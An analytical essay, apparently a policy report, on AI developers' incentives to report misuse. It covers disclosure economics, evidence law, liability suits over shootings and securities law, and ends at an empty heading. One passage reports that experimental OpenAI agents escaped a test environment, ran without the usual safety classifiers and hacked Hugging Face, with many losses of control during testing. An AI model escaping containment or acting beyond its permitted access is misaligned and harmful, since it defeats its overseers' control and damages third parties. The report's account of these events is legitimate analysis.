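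In this inequality, raising q or S always encourages disclosure, but Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, finds that stronger penalties can discourage it. In his model, the seller of an asset owes damages if buyers later discover that the seller withheld an estimate of its value. When the damages or the chance of getting caught go up, the seller discloses less often. This is probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing, which makes silence more attractive. I doubt that this effect is large for AI misuse, because the victims are usually not the developer's customers, so the prospect of compensation does not raise what customers will pay for the model.

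### The decision to look for misuse

The discussion so far has covered only misuse that the developer already knows about. But the developer first decides how hard to look for misuse, and that decision can undo the incentive to publish.

Let N be the cost to the developer if a case comes out that it never knew about. N is probably smaller than S, because the public and the courts tend to be harsher on a company that knew and kept quiet. Suppose that N = 3 and keep the other invented figures. The expected costs, before paying any investigators, are:

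| Chance that the case comes out (q) | Know and publish | Know and stay silent | Never look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 1.8 |

At q = 0.3, a developer that knows about the case prefers publishing, which costs 1.5, to staying silent, which costs 3. But never looking would have cost only 0.9. With these figures, looking is the better choice only if q is above 0.5. When q is between 0.15 and 0.5, the developer would publish whatever it found, so it would rather not look.

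The table leaves out a developer's main reason to look for misuse, which is to stop it. Banning a criminal can prevent harm that would have damaged the company later, and many developers presumably also care about the harm itself. At q = 0.3, looking is worthwhile only if stopping the misuse is worth at least 0.6 to the developer, plus the cost of the investigation. That may often be true for large developers, but it is less likely for misuse that hurts strangers and rarely comes to light.

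Policies that encourage publication can therefore fail to encourage detection. Suppose a government doubles S to 20 by punishing concealment more severely. A developer that knows about a case will now publish it if q is above 0.075 instead of 0.15. But the threshold for looking for misuse is still 0.5, because a developer that never looks has nothing to conceal. At q = 0.1, the policy even makes looking less attractive, because the lowest cost available to a developer that knows rises from 1 to 1.5, while the cost of not knowing stays at 0.3.

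A reward for publishing helps somewhat more. If B rises from 0.5 to 1, the net cost of publishing falls to 1, but at q = 0.3 not looking costs only 0.9, so the developer still won't look unless the reward raises B above 1.1. If holding developers responsible for misuse they should have found raises N from 3 to 6, the cost of not looking rises to 1.8 and looking becomes worthwhile, but developers have no more reason to publish what they already know. Rewarding publication and rewarding detection are therefore separate problems, and a policy that solves one may not help with the other or may make it worse.

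### Should disclosure be mandatory?

Polinsky and Shavell analyse the same problem for companies that sell risky products. Each company can pay to learn how much harm its product causes. It must publish the result if disclosure is mandatory, but may keep it secret if disclosure is voluntary. They find that companies learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because a company that can hide a bad result has less to fear from investigating.

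The example in which half of the developers have measured their misuse rates illustrates this, if that share is held fixed for simplicity. Under an effective mandatory rule, only developers that have not measured stay silent, so outsiders assume they have the average rate of 50. A developer that measures must publish its result, which will also be 50 on average, so it gains nothing by measuring. Under voluntary disclosure, outsiders assume a rate of 59 for a silent developer. A developer that measures can publish a result below 59 and hide anything higher, so the rate outsiders assume for it averages about 41, roughly 17 points lower than if it had not measured.

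In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, information has some value to a company even when disclosure is mandatory, because a company that knows its risks can set a better price. But the company usually gains less from the information than society does, so it investigates too little. If demand is linear, for example, the company gains only half of what the information is worth to society. Voluntary disclosure partly corrects this but leaves consumers uninformed about the worst products. Either rule can be better overall, and the model has no simple test for which.

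I think the case for voluntary disclosure is weaker for AI misuse. In the model, companies investigate because they hope to find good news that they can prove. An individual misuse case is never good news. The closest a developer can come is to report that it searched hard and found little, which is difficult to verify unless an independent auditor can check the search. In the model, the people at risk also decide whether to buy. A scam victim has no influence over whether the scammer subscribes to a chatbot, so a developer with a high misuse rate may lose few sales.

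Whether publishing bad news pays also depends on the liability rule. Polinsky and Shavell find that negligence, where a company pays only if it was careless, gives the same results as no liability, because companies take enough care to avoid paying. Under strict liability, where the company pays for all harm regardless of care, consumers expect full compensation and do not need to know the risk, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect. But if consumers can also protect themselves, a strictly liable company has a reason to publish even bad news, because consumers who take better precautions reduce the harm it must pay for. An AI developer that had to pay for every scam run on its model would similarly want banks and email companies to recognise the scammers as early as possible.

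A government could avoid the trade-off by requiring companies to investigate as well as publish, but it would have to know which investigations to ask for. Polinsky and Shavell cite US rules that make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Misuse of AI models changes quickly, so a fixed list of required searches would soon be out of date.

Enforcement creates a similar trade-off even when disclosure is mandatory. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2016) models an agency that checks whether companies have hidden information and fines those that have. Stricter enforcement makes companies report less selectively, but it also makes them search less for information. So raising the chance of detection may not help, even if the extra monitoring is free and some companies are still hiding results.

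### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

A government can also encourage reporting by reducing the penalty for offenders who report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how large the reduction should be. If an offender who doesn't report has a probability p of being caught and would then face a penalty s, the penalty for one who reports should be r = ps, or slightly less.

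Suppose the fine is $10 million and the authority catches 20% of offenders. An offender who stays silent pays $2 million on average, so a company that only cares about averages would report itself if doing so reduced the fine to $1.9 million. A company that dislikes uncertainty would report itself even if the reduced fine were somewhat higher. Either way, breaking the rule remains almost as expensive as before, so the discount barely weakens deterrence.

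The authority also saves money because it has fewer companies to inspect. Suppose 40 out of 100 companies have broken the rule, and the authority inspects 20% of those that haven't reported themselves. If none report, it carries out 20 inspections. If all 40 do, it carries out 12. Early reports can also reduce the harm, for example when a company admits to a toxic spill in time for somebody to contain it.

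The discount should shrink as the evidence builds up. If the authority already has a 70% chance of proving the case, a company that reports itself should pay about $7 million. A discount that is too generous encourages offences. If a company that reports itself pays only $500,000, any violation worth more than that to the company is profitable as long as it confesses afterwards.

Kaplow and Shavell thought that the discounts offered in practice were often too small to persuade people to report themselves if they had a good chance of escaping punishment. They added that some offenders underestimate the risk of punishment and others do not know they have done anything wrong, such as a company that does not realise a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Similarly, a discount cannot persuade a developer that never looks for misuse to report cases it does not know about.

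With the invented figures and q = 0.1, silence costs 1 and publishing costs 1.5, so a developer that knows about a case keeps quiet. A safe harbour, meaning a legal rule that shields companies that report, could reduce P from 2 to 1.4. Publishing would then cost 0.9, so the developer would publish. But never looking for misuse would still cost only 0.3, so the safe harbour would have to push P below 0.8 before looking became cheaper. It might be easier to protect only developers that run a serious detection programme, which would directly reward looking.

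Kaplow and Shavell's theory applies to misuse only to a limited extent, for two reasons. In their model, offenders report harm they caused themselves, whereas a misuse report is mainly about someone else's offence. The developer's own fault, if any, lies in weak safeguards or a slow response. Their model also assumes an authority that controls the whole penalty, but a regulator can promise to reduce only part of what a developer risks by publishing, because much of that risk comes from journalists, customers and private lawsuits.

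### Which of these quantities has anybody measured?

Nobody seems to have measured B, P, q, S or N for AI developers, so the theory can show the direction of an incentive but not its strength. The probability q is especially hard to measure because outsiders never learn of the cases that stay hidden. Developers could roughly estimate it for the cases they know about by counting how often those they kept private later became public, but this estimate would not cover cases they never found.

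P and B are hard to separate from everything else that affects a developer's reputation. A company that publishes a misuse report and then wins a government contract might have won it anyway. S and N depend on how courts and the public treat a developer that knew about a danger compared with one that did not. A few prominent cases would be weak evidence of how they usually treat either.

It is also unknown how much more misuse each developer would detect if it spent more on looking. Verrecchia warns that results in this field are very sensitive to each model's assumptions, which is a good reason to rely on the invented figures only for the direction of the incentives. The most useful number would probably be the gap between S and N. If courts penalized developers equally for failing to look and for keeping quiet about what they found, not looking would no longer cost less.

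## Can a developer's own disclosures be used against it in court?

In an American court, somebody who sues an AI developer can use almost anything the developer has published. In the two most detailed complaints about a 2025 mass shooting and ChatGPT, the plaintiffs rely mainly on OpenAI's descriptions of its safeguards and its accounts of how they failed. Neither plaintiff cites a misuse report. Misuse reports may therefore carry less legal risk than statements about safety.

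### What plaintiffs have quoted so far

In April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University killed two people and wounded several others, including Madison Askins, a bystander. She sued OpenAI in federal court in July 2026. Her complaint (Leger, *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2026) alleges that ChatGPT answered the gunman's questions about his weapons, how many victims would attract national news coverage, and when the student union was busiest.

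Leger, her lawyer, quotes two passages from an OpenAI web page. In the first, OpenAI explains that when it detects users planning to harm others, a small team reviews their conversations, can ban the users, and may tell the police about an imminent threat. In the second, OpenAI writes that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". Leger introduces the second passage with "go on to admit", and also uses "admitted" to describe OpenAI's explanation of why it released an overly flattering version of ChatGPT.

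Florida's attorney general had sued a month earlier over the same shooting and many other harms. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI wrote that the model, given unsafe input, might produce content such as "advice on committing crimes". Florida treats this as proof that OpenAI had known about the danger for years.

OpenAI had been publishing misuse reports for more than two years by then, so both sets of lawyers could have cited them. They probably didn't because examples of propaganda networks and romance scams do not help to prove a case about a shooting. Florida took its examples of violent users from news stories, a court hearing and other people's lawsuits. The absence of the reports from the complaints doesn't show that developers could safely publish cases of violent users, because they have hardly published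 any. The complaints would look the same if developers had left those cases out for fear of being sued.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and misleading adults about safety testing. They also call the harm from its "cyberhacking agents" foreseeable. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reported that Iowa's attorney general, when announcing the suits, quoted an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits.

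The quickest legal use of a published account came in a case of model misbehaviour, not misuse. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By early August, 15 states were demanding answers, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). In the states' letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) supported an accusation of carelessness by quoting a published description of the test, in which the agent ran "without production classifiers", the filters that normally stop risky hacking.

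California sued over the same attack in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls OpenAI's public statements about the attack "self-serving". *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control during testing, then answered subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI". California's stated grievance is that OpenAI withheld details, which saying less in public would not have addressed, but a developer might still conclude that companies which talk about their failures attract lawsuits.

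The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's statements show knowledge and fault, but no court has yet decided in these cases whether they do.

### How a blog post becomes evidence

Courts usually refuse to accept a statement made outside the courtroom (hearsay) as proof that its contents are true, because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lifts this restriction when one side offers the other side's own words. It covers statements by the company, by people it authorised to speak for it, and by employees about their work. Neutral and even boastful statements qualify as well as confessions, so Leger's word "admit" makes no difference. State courts, where the attorneys general sued, have similar rules.

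The rule makes a misuse report easier to use against its publisher than in its defence. Askins can offer OpenAI's web page to prove that safeguards weaken in long chats, but OpenAI generally cannot offer the same page to prove that it reviews dangerous conversations. It would instead have to call the reviewers as witnesses, and her lawyers could then question them about every case they missed.

The judge still decides whether the statement is relevant, and can exclude it if it would unfairly prejudice the jury. If a plaintiff uses earlier incidents to show that a company knew about a danger, courts usually require those incidents to be substantially similar to the one that caused the harm. OpenAI's report on a Chinese influence operation would almost certainly fail this test in a case about a shooting.

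A developer's disclosures matter most at the start of a lawsuit. Once a lawsuit survives the first motion to dismiss, the plaintiff can demand the developer's internal documents, including records of misuse it never published. Before then, the plaintiff has to build a plausible claim from what they can already find. The Florida Attorney General, for example, pleads "upon personal knowledge" about OpenAI's public statements and only "upon information and belief" about everything else. Publishing a misuse case therefore adds legal risk mainly by enabling lawsuits that would otherwise never have started or would have failed early.

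Even then, a victim sometimes has better evidence from sources other than the developer's disclosures. For example, prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reading the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, according to a press release from the Florida Attorney General.

### What does a disclosure prove?

Most of these claims depend on notice, meaning what a company knew or should have known about a danger before the harm occurred. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable company would have foreseen this general kind of harm and done more to prevent it. A product liability claim for failure to warn usually depends on whether the maker knew or could have known about the risk. Knowledge also affects the size of an award. Florida allows punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant, only for intentional misconduct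 or gross negligence.

Three kinds of information could establish notice, and they differ a great deal in how much they prove.

| Information | Example | What it could help to prove | Main weakness for the plaintiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| General misuse report | Anthropic's August 2025 account of data extortion | Later extortion of the same kind was foreseeable | Reveals little about other harms |
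| Statement about safeguards | OpenAI on long conversations | The developer knew of a flaw that affected many users | May postdate the harm |
| Knowledge of one user | A flagged account | The developer knew this person was dangerous | Usually stays private until a lawsuit or a leak |

Several of the quotations in the Askins case are weaker evidence because of their dates. OpenAI published its explanation of the overly flattering model on 29 April 2025 and described the fault as part of "last week's" update. The shooting was on 17 April, before that update, so the update could not have affected the gunman. Leger can still use the explanation to argue that OpenAI controls how agreeable ChatGPT is, but it is poor evidence of what OpenAI knew before the attack. The page about human review and long conversations dates from August 2025. Its statement that OpenAI had "learned over time" about the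 weakness suggests earlier knowledge but gives no date.

The GPT-4 report is better evidence of notice because OpenAI published it two years before the shooting, but it is very general. Florida's quotation also omits some words in the middle. OpenAI could ask the court to let the jury see the rest of the document, which describes how the company trained the model to refuse such requests. The jury might then conclude that OpenAI took a known problem seriously, or that it sold the product despite knowing about the problem.

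A developer's knowledge about a particular user is potentially the most damaging kind. Leger pleads that OpenAI had "actual knowledge" of the gunman's intentions because his messages were in its logs, although he also alleges that nobody escalated them for human review. As an alternative, he pleads wilful blindness, meaning that OpenAI deliberately avoided the truth. If courts treated stored messages as knowledge, never looking for misuse would expose a developer to almost as much liability as finding it and keeping quiet.

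The Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) reduces the legal risk of knowing in general terms that criminals use a service. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that social media companies had aided the attack because they knew the group used their services and did too little to remove it. The Court unanimously held that this was not enough without a closer link between the companies and the attack. The case concerned a federal terrorism statute, so it does not bind courts applying Florida's law on aiding and abetting, but they may find its reasoning persuasive. A report that describes criminals misusing a model mostly proves the kind of general awareness that the Court found insufficient.

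What a developer knows privately can also become public without its help. Citing a Wall Street Journal podcast, Leger alleges that OpenAI staff met in summer 2025 to discuss about ten users who had talked about extreme violence, and that senior leaders decided not to report most of them. One later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Leger concedes that the meeting took place after Askins was hurt, but he offers it as evidence of the company's attitude toward potential victims.

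### When candour weakens a claim

The state suits rely heavily on consumer protection law, which prohibits misleading people. The Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring the public that ChatGPT is safe and adequately tested, and asks for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The offence in such a case is the misleading reassurance, so a company can cite a candid account of misuse as evidence that it did not hide the problem. This evidence might be weak, since few customers read threat reports and many see advertisements.

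Failure-to-warn claims have a similar effect. Leger alleges that OpenAI did not adequately warn people that ChatGPT might keep engaging with a dangerous user, yet he quotes the company's description of safeguards that degrade over many messages. If OpenAI had published that description before the shooting, the failure-to-warn claim would be harder to win. But earlier publication would also have given Askins better evidence that the company knew its safeguards degraded, and a warning is of little use to a bystander when someone else is using the chatbot.

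A developer's lawyers therefore have reason to object to vague safety promises at least as strongly as to specific bad news, and in practice they may object to both.

### Are repairs and internal reviews protected?

Developers usually change something after they find misuse. If juries could treat these changes as evidence that the old version was unsafe, companies would hesitate to make them. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 therefore excludes evidence of later safety measures when a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. A plaintiff can still use the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

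In a suit over a misuse incident, the rule would cover the sentences in a typical misuse report about banning the user and adjusting the filters, but probably not the account of how the user got past the old filters. Several federal appeals courts have held that the rule covers the repair but not the investigation behind it. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), for example, the court allowed evidence from a test that the manufacturer ran after a crash. The Ninth Circuit read the rule more broadly in *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), treating a police department's internal investigation as a remedial measure. None of these decisions binds the court hearing the Askins case.

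The rule also covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's own injury. Suppose a developer publishes a report of misuse in March and strengthens its filters in April, and a second criminal uses the same method to harm someone in June. The June victim can use both the March report and the April change as evidence of what the developer knew and could do before June. Each report therefore adds to the evidence available to future victims, although the developer's internal files would contain much of the same information.

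Companies have sometimes asked for a "self-critical analysis" privilege to keep honest internal reviews out of court. The idea comes from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal trial court refused to let a patient's family see the minutes of a hospital's staff reviews, reasoning that doctors would stop criticising each other if outsiders could read them. Few courts have extended the privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect routine safety reviews, partly because companies have other good reasons to conduct them.

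This privilege depends on confidentiality, so it could never protect a published report. It would matter for the material behind the report, such as the cases a developer left out and the emails about why. Without it, a developer that counts its violent users creates a record that a plaintiff can later demand. Involving lawyers in the investigation may protect some of the documents, but not the underlying facts.

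### Does monitoring create a duty to protect strangers?

American law does not generally require one person to protect another from a criminal. But someone who volunteers to protect them can be liable for doing it carelessly, under a doctrine called negligent undertaking. In *Clay Electric Cooperative v. Johnson* (2003), a truck had killed a boy who was walking in the dark near a streetlight that was out. The Florida Supreme Court let his family sue the utility that had taken on the job of maintaining the streetlights.

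Leger applies the same idea to ChatGPT. He argues that OpenAI chose to monitor conversations and decide which ones to pass to the police, and so took on a duty to do this with reasonable care. OpenAI's public description of its review team makes it much easier to show that the company made this choice. If courts accept this theory, a developer that monitors nobody would avoid a duty that a more careful competitor has accepted.

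However, volunteering is only the first requirement. Under the usual version of the doctrine, the plaintiff must also show that the company's careless work increased the danger, that the company took over a duty somebody else owed to the victim, or that the harm resulted from people relying on the protection, as pedestrians might rely on a streetlight. Askins presumably was not relying on OpenAI's review of chats when going to the student union. Leger pleads that OpenAI's carelessness increased the risk, but a court could reply that imperfect monitoring left her no worse off than no monitoring would have.

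Congress addressed a similar problem in the 1990s. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court held that an online service could be liable for a defamatory post partly because it moderated its message boards. A rival that did no moderation had avoided liability a few years earlier. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects services from liability for other people's posts and for removing objectionable material in good faith. The second protection might help a developer that wrongly bans a user, but it fits less well when a developer is accused of failing to ban one.

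Other claims in the same complaint would penalise a company for not monitoring. The negligence counts cover what OpenAI "should have known", and Leger lists risk detection and human review among the precautions a reasonable developer would take. The net effect on the incentive to monitor depends on which theory courts accept, and they could accept both.

### What can a developer say in its defence?

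Causation is probably the developer's strongest defence. Askins has to show that ChatGPT's answers contributed to her injuries, even though another person decided to shoot her. Leger alleges that the gunman could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. But by Leger's account, the gunman first tried a shotgun, after asking ChatGPT how to operate it, and switched to a handgun when the shotgun did not fire. OpenAI could argue that the shotgun advice caused no injury, and that what ChatGPT told him about the handgun could be found in any manual.

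Misuse reports can weaken this defence because they often describe how much the model contributed. In its September 2026 report, for example, Anthropic attributed nearly all of the work in one part of a hacking campaign to AI agents. A victim of that campaign could quote the statement against the company. Developers therefore have a legal reason to play down the model's role, although readers need an accurate description to understand the threat.

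Many states would also bar a victim of that campaign from suing for negligence over purely financial losses, which are often the main result of a data theft. A victim that is also an Anthropic customer may have signed a contract limiting the company's liability. These limits make a report on extortion less risky to publish than a report on an attempted murder. In the Hugging Face case, Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes a suit by a public interest law nonprofit that was not itself a victim.

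Section 230's protection covers only information provided by somebody else. A chatbot generates its own answers, and the statute does not protect a company that is partly responsible for creating the content. Leger makes this argument in advance, and adds that he is suing over OpenAI's design and testing, not over what a third party wrote. OpenAI can reply that the answers depend on users' prompts and on other people's text. It is unclear how the court hearing Askins's case will rule.

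Developers also argue that chatbot output is speech protected by the First Amendment. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument and let claims about the app's design proceed. That was a preliminary ruling by a single trial court. Even if the defence succeeds for chatbot answers, it would not keep a misuse report out of evidence. The Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that the First Amendment does not stop courts from using a person's words to prove motive or intent.

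A developer can present its misuse programme as evidence of reasonable care. Its investigators can testify that they look for dangerous users, ban them and warn other companies. This evidence should help most against a claim for punitive damages, because a plaintiff will find it hard to show that the company consciously disregarded the public while it was spending money on the problem. The evidence helps less if the jury hears that the programme missed the person who hurt the plaintiff.

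The same evidence could hurt competitors that do less. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though most owners did not carry radios. Similarly, a plaintiff could use one developer's published methods to show that another could have detected the same misuse. Leger already makes a similar argument, citing Anthropic's research on adjusting a model's personality to argue that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT less agreeable. Because the research is not OpenAI's own statement, he would probably need an expert witness to present the point to a jury.

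### What changes for a listed company?

Anthropic began trading on the stock market in November 2026, so its shareholders can now argue that a misleading misuse report affected the price they paid. Fortune (2026) reported in June that several states sent OpenAI a subpoena about user safety while it was preparing to list. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* noted that Florida's suit came weeks before the planned offering. A company going public has to describe its important lawsuits and risks to investors, so a lawsuit over misuse can also become a disclosure problem.

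The document a company files before selling shares carries the strictest liability. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can recover losses from an important error or omission in it without proving intent to deceive. If investors paid $100 a share and the price fell to $90 after they learned about serious misuse that the filing should have disclosed, they could claim up to $10 a share, minus any part of the fall that the company proved had another cause. Anthropic published its 44-case report before its filing became public in October, so investors would struggle to argue that it hid those cases. The company would face a greater risk from serious cases it knew about but had not disclosed.

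Later statements, including reports on a company's website, fall under Rule 10b-5. It prohibits false statements and misleading half-truths, but investors must prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate this part of the rule. A listed developer that publishes no misuse report therefore faces less risk under Rule 10b-5 than one that publishes a selective report and implies that it is complete. Anthropic reduces this risk by stating that it chose its most notable cases. A company that reported a fall in misuse without mentioning that it had halved its investigations team would be much more exposed to a claim.

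Publishing real cases of misuse can also help protect a listed developer from the accusation that it presented misuse as merely hypothetical. In a 2021 case against Google's parent, Alphabet, the Ninth Circuit let investors sue because the company had allegedly warned that security problems might occur when it already knew of one. But a published report might lower the share price, and investors could then sue over earlier, more optimistic statements, arguing that the report revealed the truth. A referral to the police does not usually move the share price, which gives a listed developer a reason to prefer private disclosure.

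Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to monitor serious risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a suit proceed against the directors of an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Shareholders rarely win these cases, since they have to show bad faith, not just poor judgement. But directors can be liable if they never ask about a central risk, and an AI developer's board would struggle to argue that misuse of its models isn't a central risk.

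## What has staying silent or reporting late cost developers?

The best evidence on the consequences of staying silent comes from OpenAI's decision in June 2025 not to tell Canadian police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people. The decision has led to at least 38 lawsuits, an apology from the chief executive and looser criteria for reporting users to the police. No court appears to have awarded damages yet.

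### From a banned account to 38 lawsuits

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a teenager in British Columbia. She had spent several days describing scenarios involving gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated what to do, according to a Wall Street Journal story reproduced in AI Incident Database's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's reporting, management decided against contacting Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account, but the teenager opened a second one, which the company says it discovered only after her name became public.

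On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the national police, the RCMP, after it learned of the attack, according to The Republic. The public learned of the June decision about ten days after the attack, when the Journal published its story. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) also reported that the company had banned the account without referring the user to police.

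Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met senior OpenAI leaders on 24 February. He said afterwards that he was disappointed they had presented no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Two days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent him a letter listing changes.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge in a letter quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026). The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman the same month. On 2 September, thirty people who had been at the school during the attack filed their own complaints in federal court in San Francisco, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). David Eby,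 the premier of British Columbia, said the new suits resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, says it walked away* (2026). The province also sued on 21 September, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

### What OpenAI confirms and what it disputes

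The two sides agree that OpenAI flagged the account, had people review it, banned it and did not tell the police. They disagree about what the reviewers concluded, who made the decision and why.

| Question | OpenAI's account | The plaintiffs' allegation |
|---|---|---|
| What did the June review find? | No "credible and imminent planning" | A credible threat of gun violence against real people |
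| Did the safety team want to tell the police? | It considered a referral | It recommended one |
| Who decided? | Not Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
| Why? | The case did not meet the threshold for a referral | To protect the company's reputation |

The Journal's sources partly support the plaintiffs. They described alarmed staff who urged the company to contact the police, which is weaker than a formal recommendation from the safety team. The allegation about Lehane has less support. The plaintiffs make it "on information and belief", meaning they think it is true but do not claim direct knowledge, and they have not named Lehane as a defendant. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that Lehane had no part in the original decision and that the investigators report to Kwon himself. He also denied that public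 relations or politics play any role in these decisions, but did not identify in his statement who made this one.

Internal messages could settle most of these questions if the lawsuits get far enough for the plaintiffs to demand them.

### Did OpenAI have a duty to warn anyone?

The best-known exception to the rule that nobody has to protect strangers from a criminal comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her. Campus police briefly detained the student at the psychologist's request, then let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and the student killed her about two months later.

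The California Supreme Court held that her parents could sue. If a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim or calling the police.

The duty in *Tarasoff* is difficult to apply to OpenAI because it depends on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and OpenAI has no such relationship with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. A federal appeals court whose rulings bind the San Francisco court also held, in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), that a social network owed no duty of care to a user who died after buying drugs from someone he met there. However, that network only connected people, whereas ChatGPT wrote half of each conversation, and OpenAI's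 staff had reviewed this user. If trained reviewers concluded that she was dangerous, OpenAI's position was closer to that of the psychologist in *Tarasoff*.

The plaintiffs may also need to show who was in danger. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in the neighbourhood but had not said which one. He killed a five-year-old within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because the threat was not against an identifiable victim. News reports don't make clear whether the Tumbler Ridge attacker named the school or anybody in it when she used the first account.

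A *Tarasoff* duty for AI developers would increase the legal risk of finding a dangerous user and saying nothing, so it should lead to more referrals. But if the duty applied only to users whom a person had reviewed, a developer could reduce its liability by reviewing fewer of them. Justice Clark, dissenting in *Tarasoff*, worried that patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment or be less open during it, and that violence would increase as a result. A similar risk here is that dangerous users would move to models they can run on their own computers, where no developer can see them.

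### The apology and OpenAI's motions

In his letter, Altman recognised the "harm and irreversible loss" the town had suffered and apologised for OpenAI's failure to alert the police. The plaintiffs can offer the letter as an admission, since courts let one side use the other side's own statements. I doubt it adds much to their case, because OpenAI had confirmed two months earlier that it did not call the police, and a company can regret a decision without conceding that the law required a different one.

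O'Leary's letter to the minister could do OpenAI more damage. She wrote that under its current criteria, the company would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it today. She also wrote that OpenAI began refining those criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so it had apparently loosened at least some of them before the attack. The rule that keeps later safety improvements out of evidence might therefore not cover this change. The plaintiffs could then ask why OpenAI did not recheck the accounts it had already banned for violence.

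This creates an awkward incentive, because a company that improves its criteria and admits that an old case would now meet them gives plaintiffs better evidence than a company that changes nothing. But O'Leary was writing to a government that had just complained about the lack of new measures, so saying nothing would also have had disadvantages.

Weichel (2026) reported on 18 September, in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, that OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss. The company argues that the cases belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the cases raise questions about the province's police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools. This list suggests that OpenAI may also dispute causation by arguing that other institutions had chances to prevent the attack. The court does not appear to have ruled on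 the motions by early December 2026. If it dismisses the cases because they belong in British Columbia, it will not have decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

Moving the cases to Canada would probably make them much cheaper for OpenAI. Since *Andrews v. Grand & Toy Alberta* (1978), Canadian courts have capped compensation for pain and suffering, and the cap, which rises with inflation, is now somewhat over C$400,000. British Columbia's wrongful death law generally gives families nothing for grief, so a claim for the death of a child can be worth very little. The province's Apology Act of 2006 also stops courts from treating an apology as proof of fault, even if the apology admits fault. The expected legal cost of staying silent about a dangerous user therefore depends a lot on where the victims can sue.

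### Do referrals expose the product's role?

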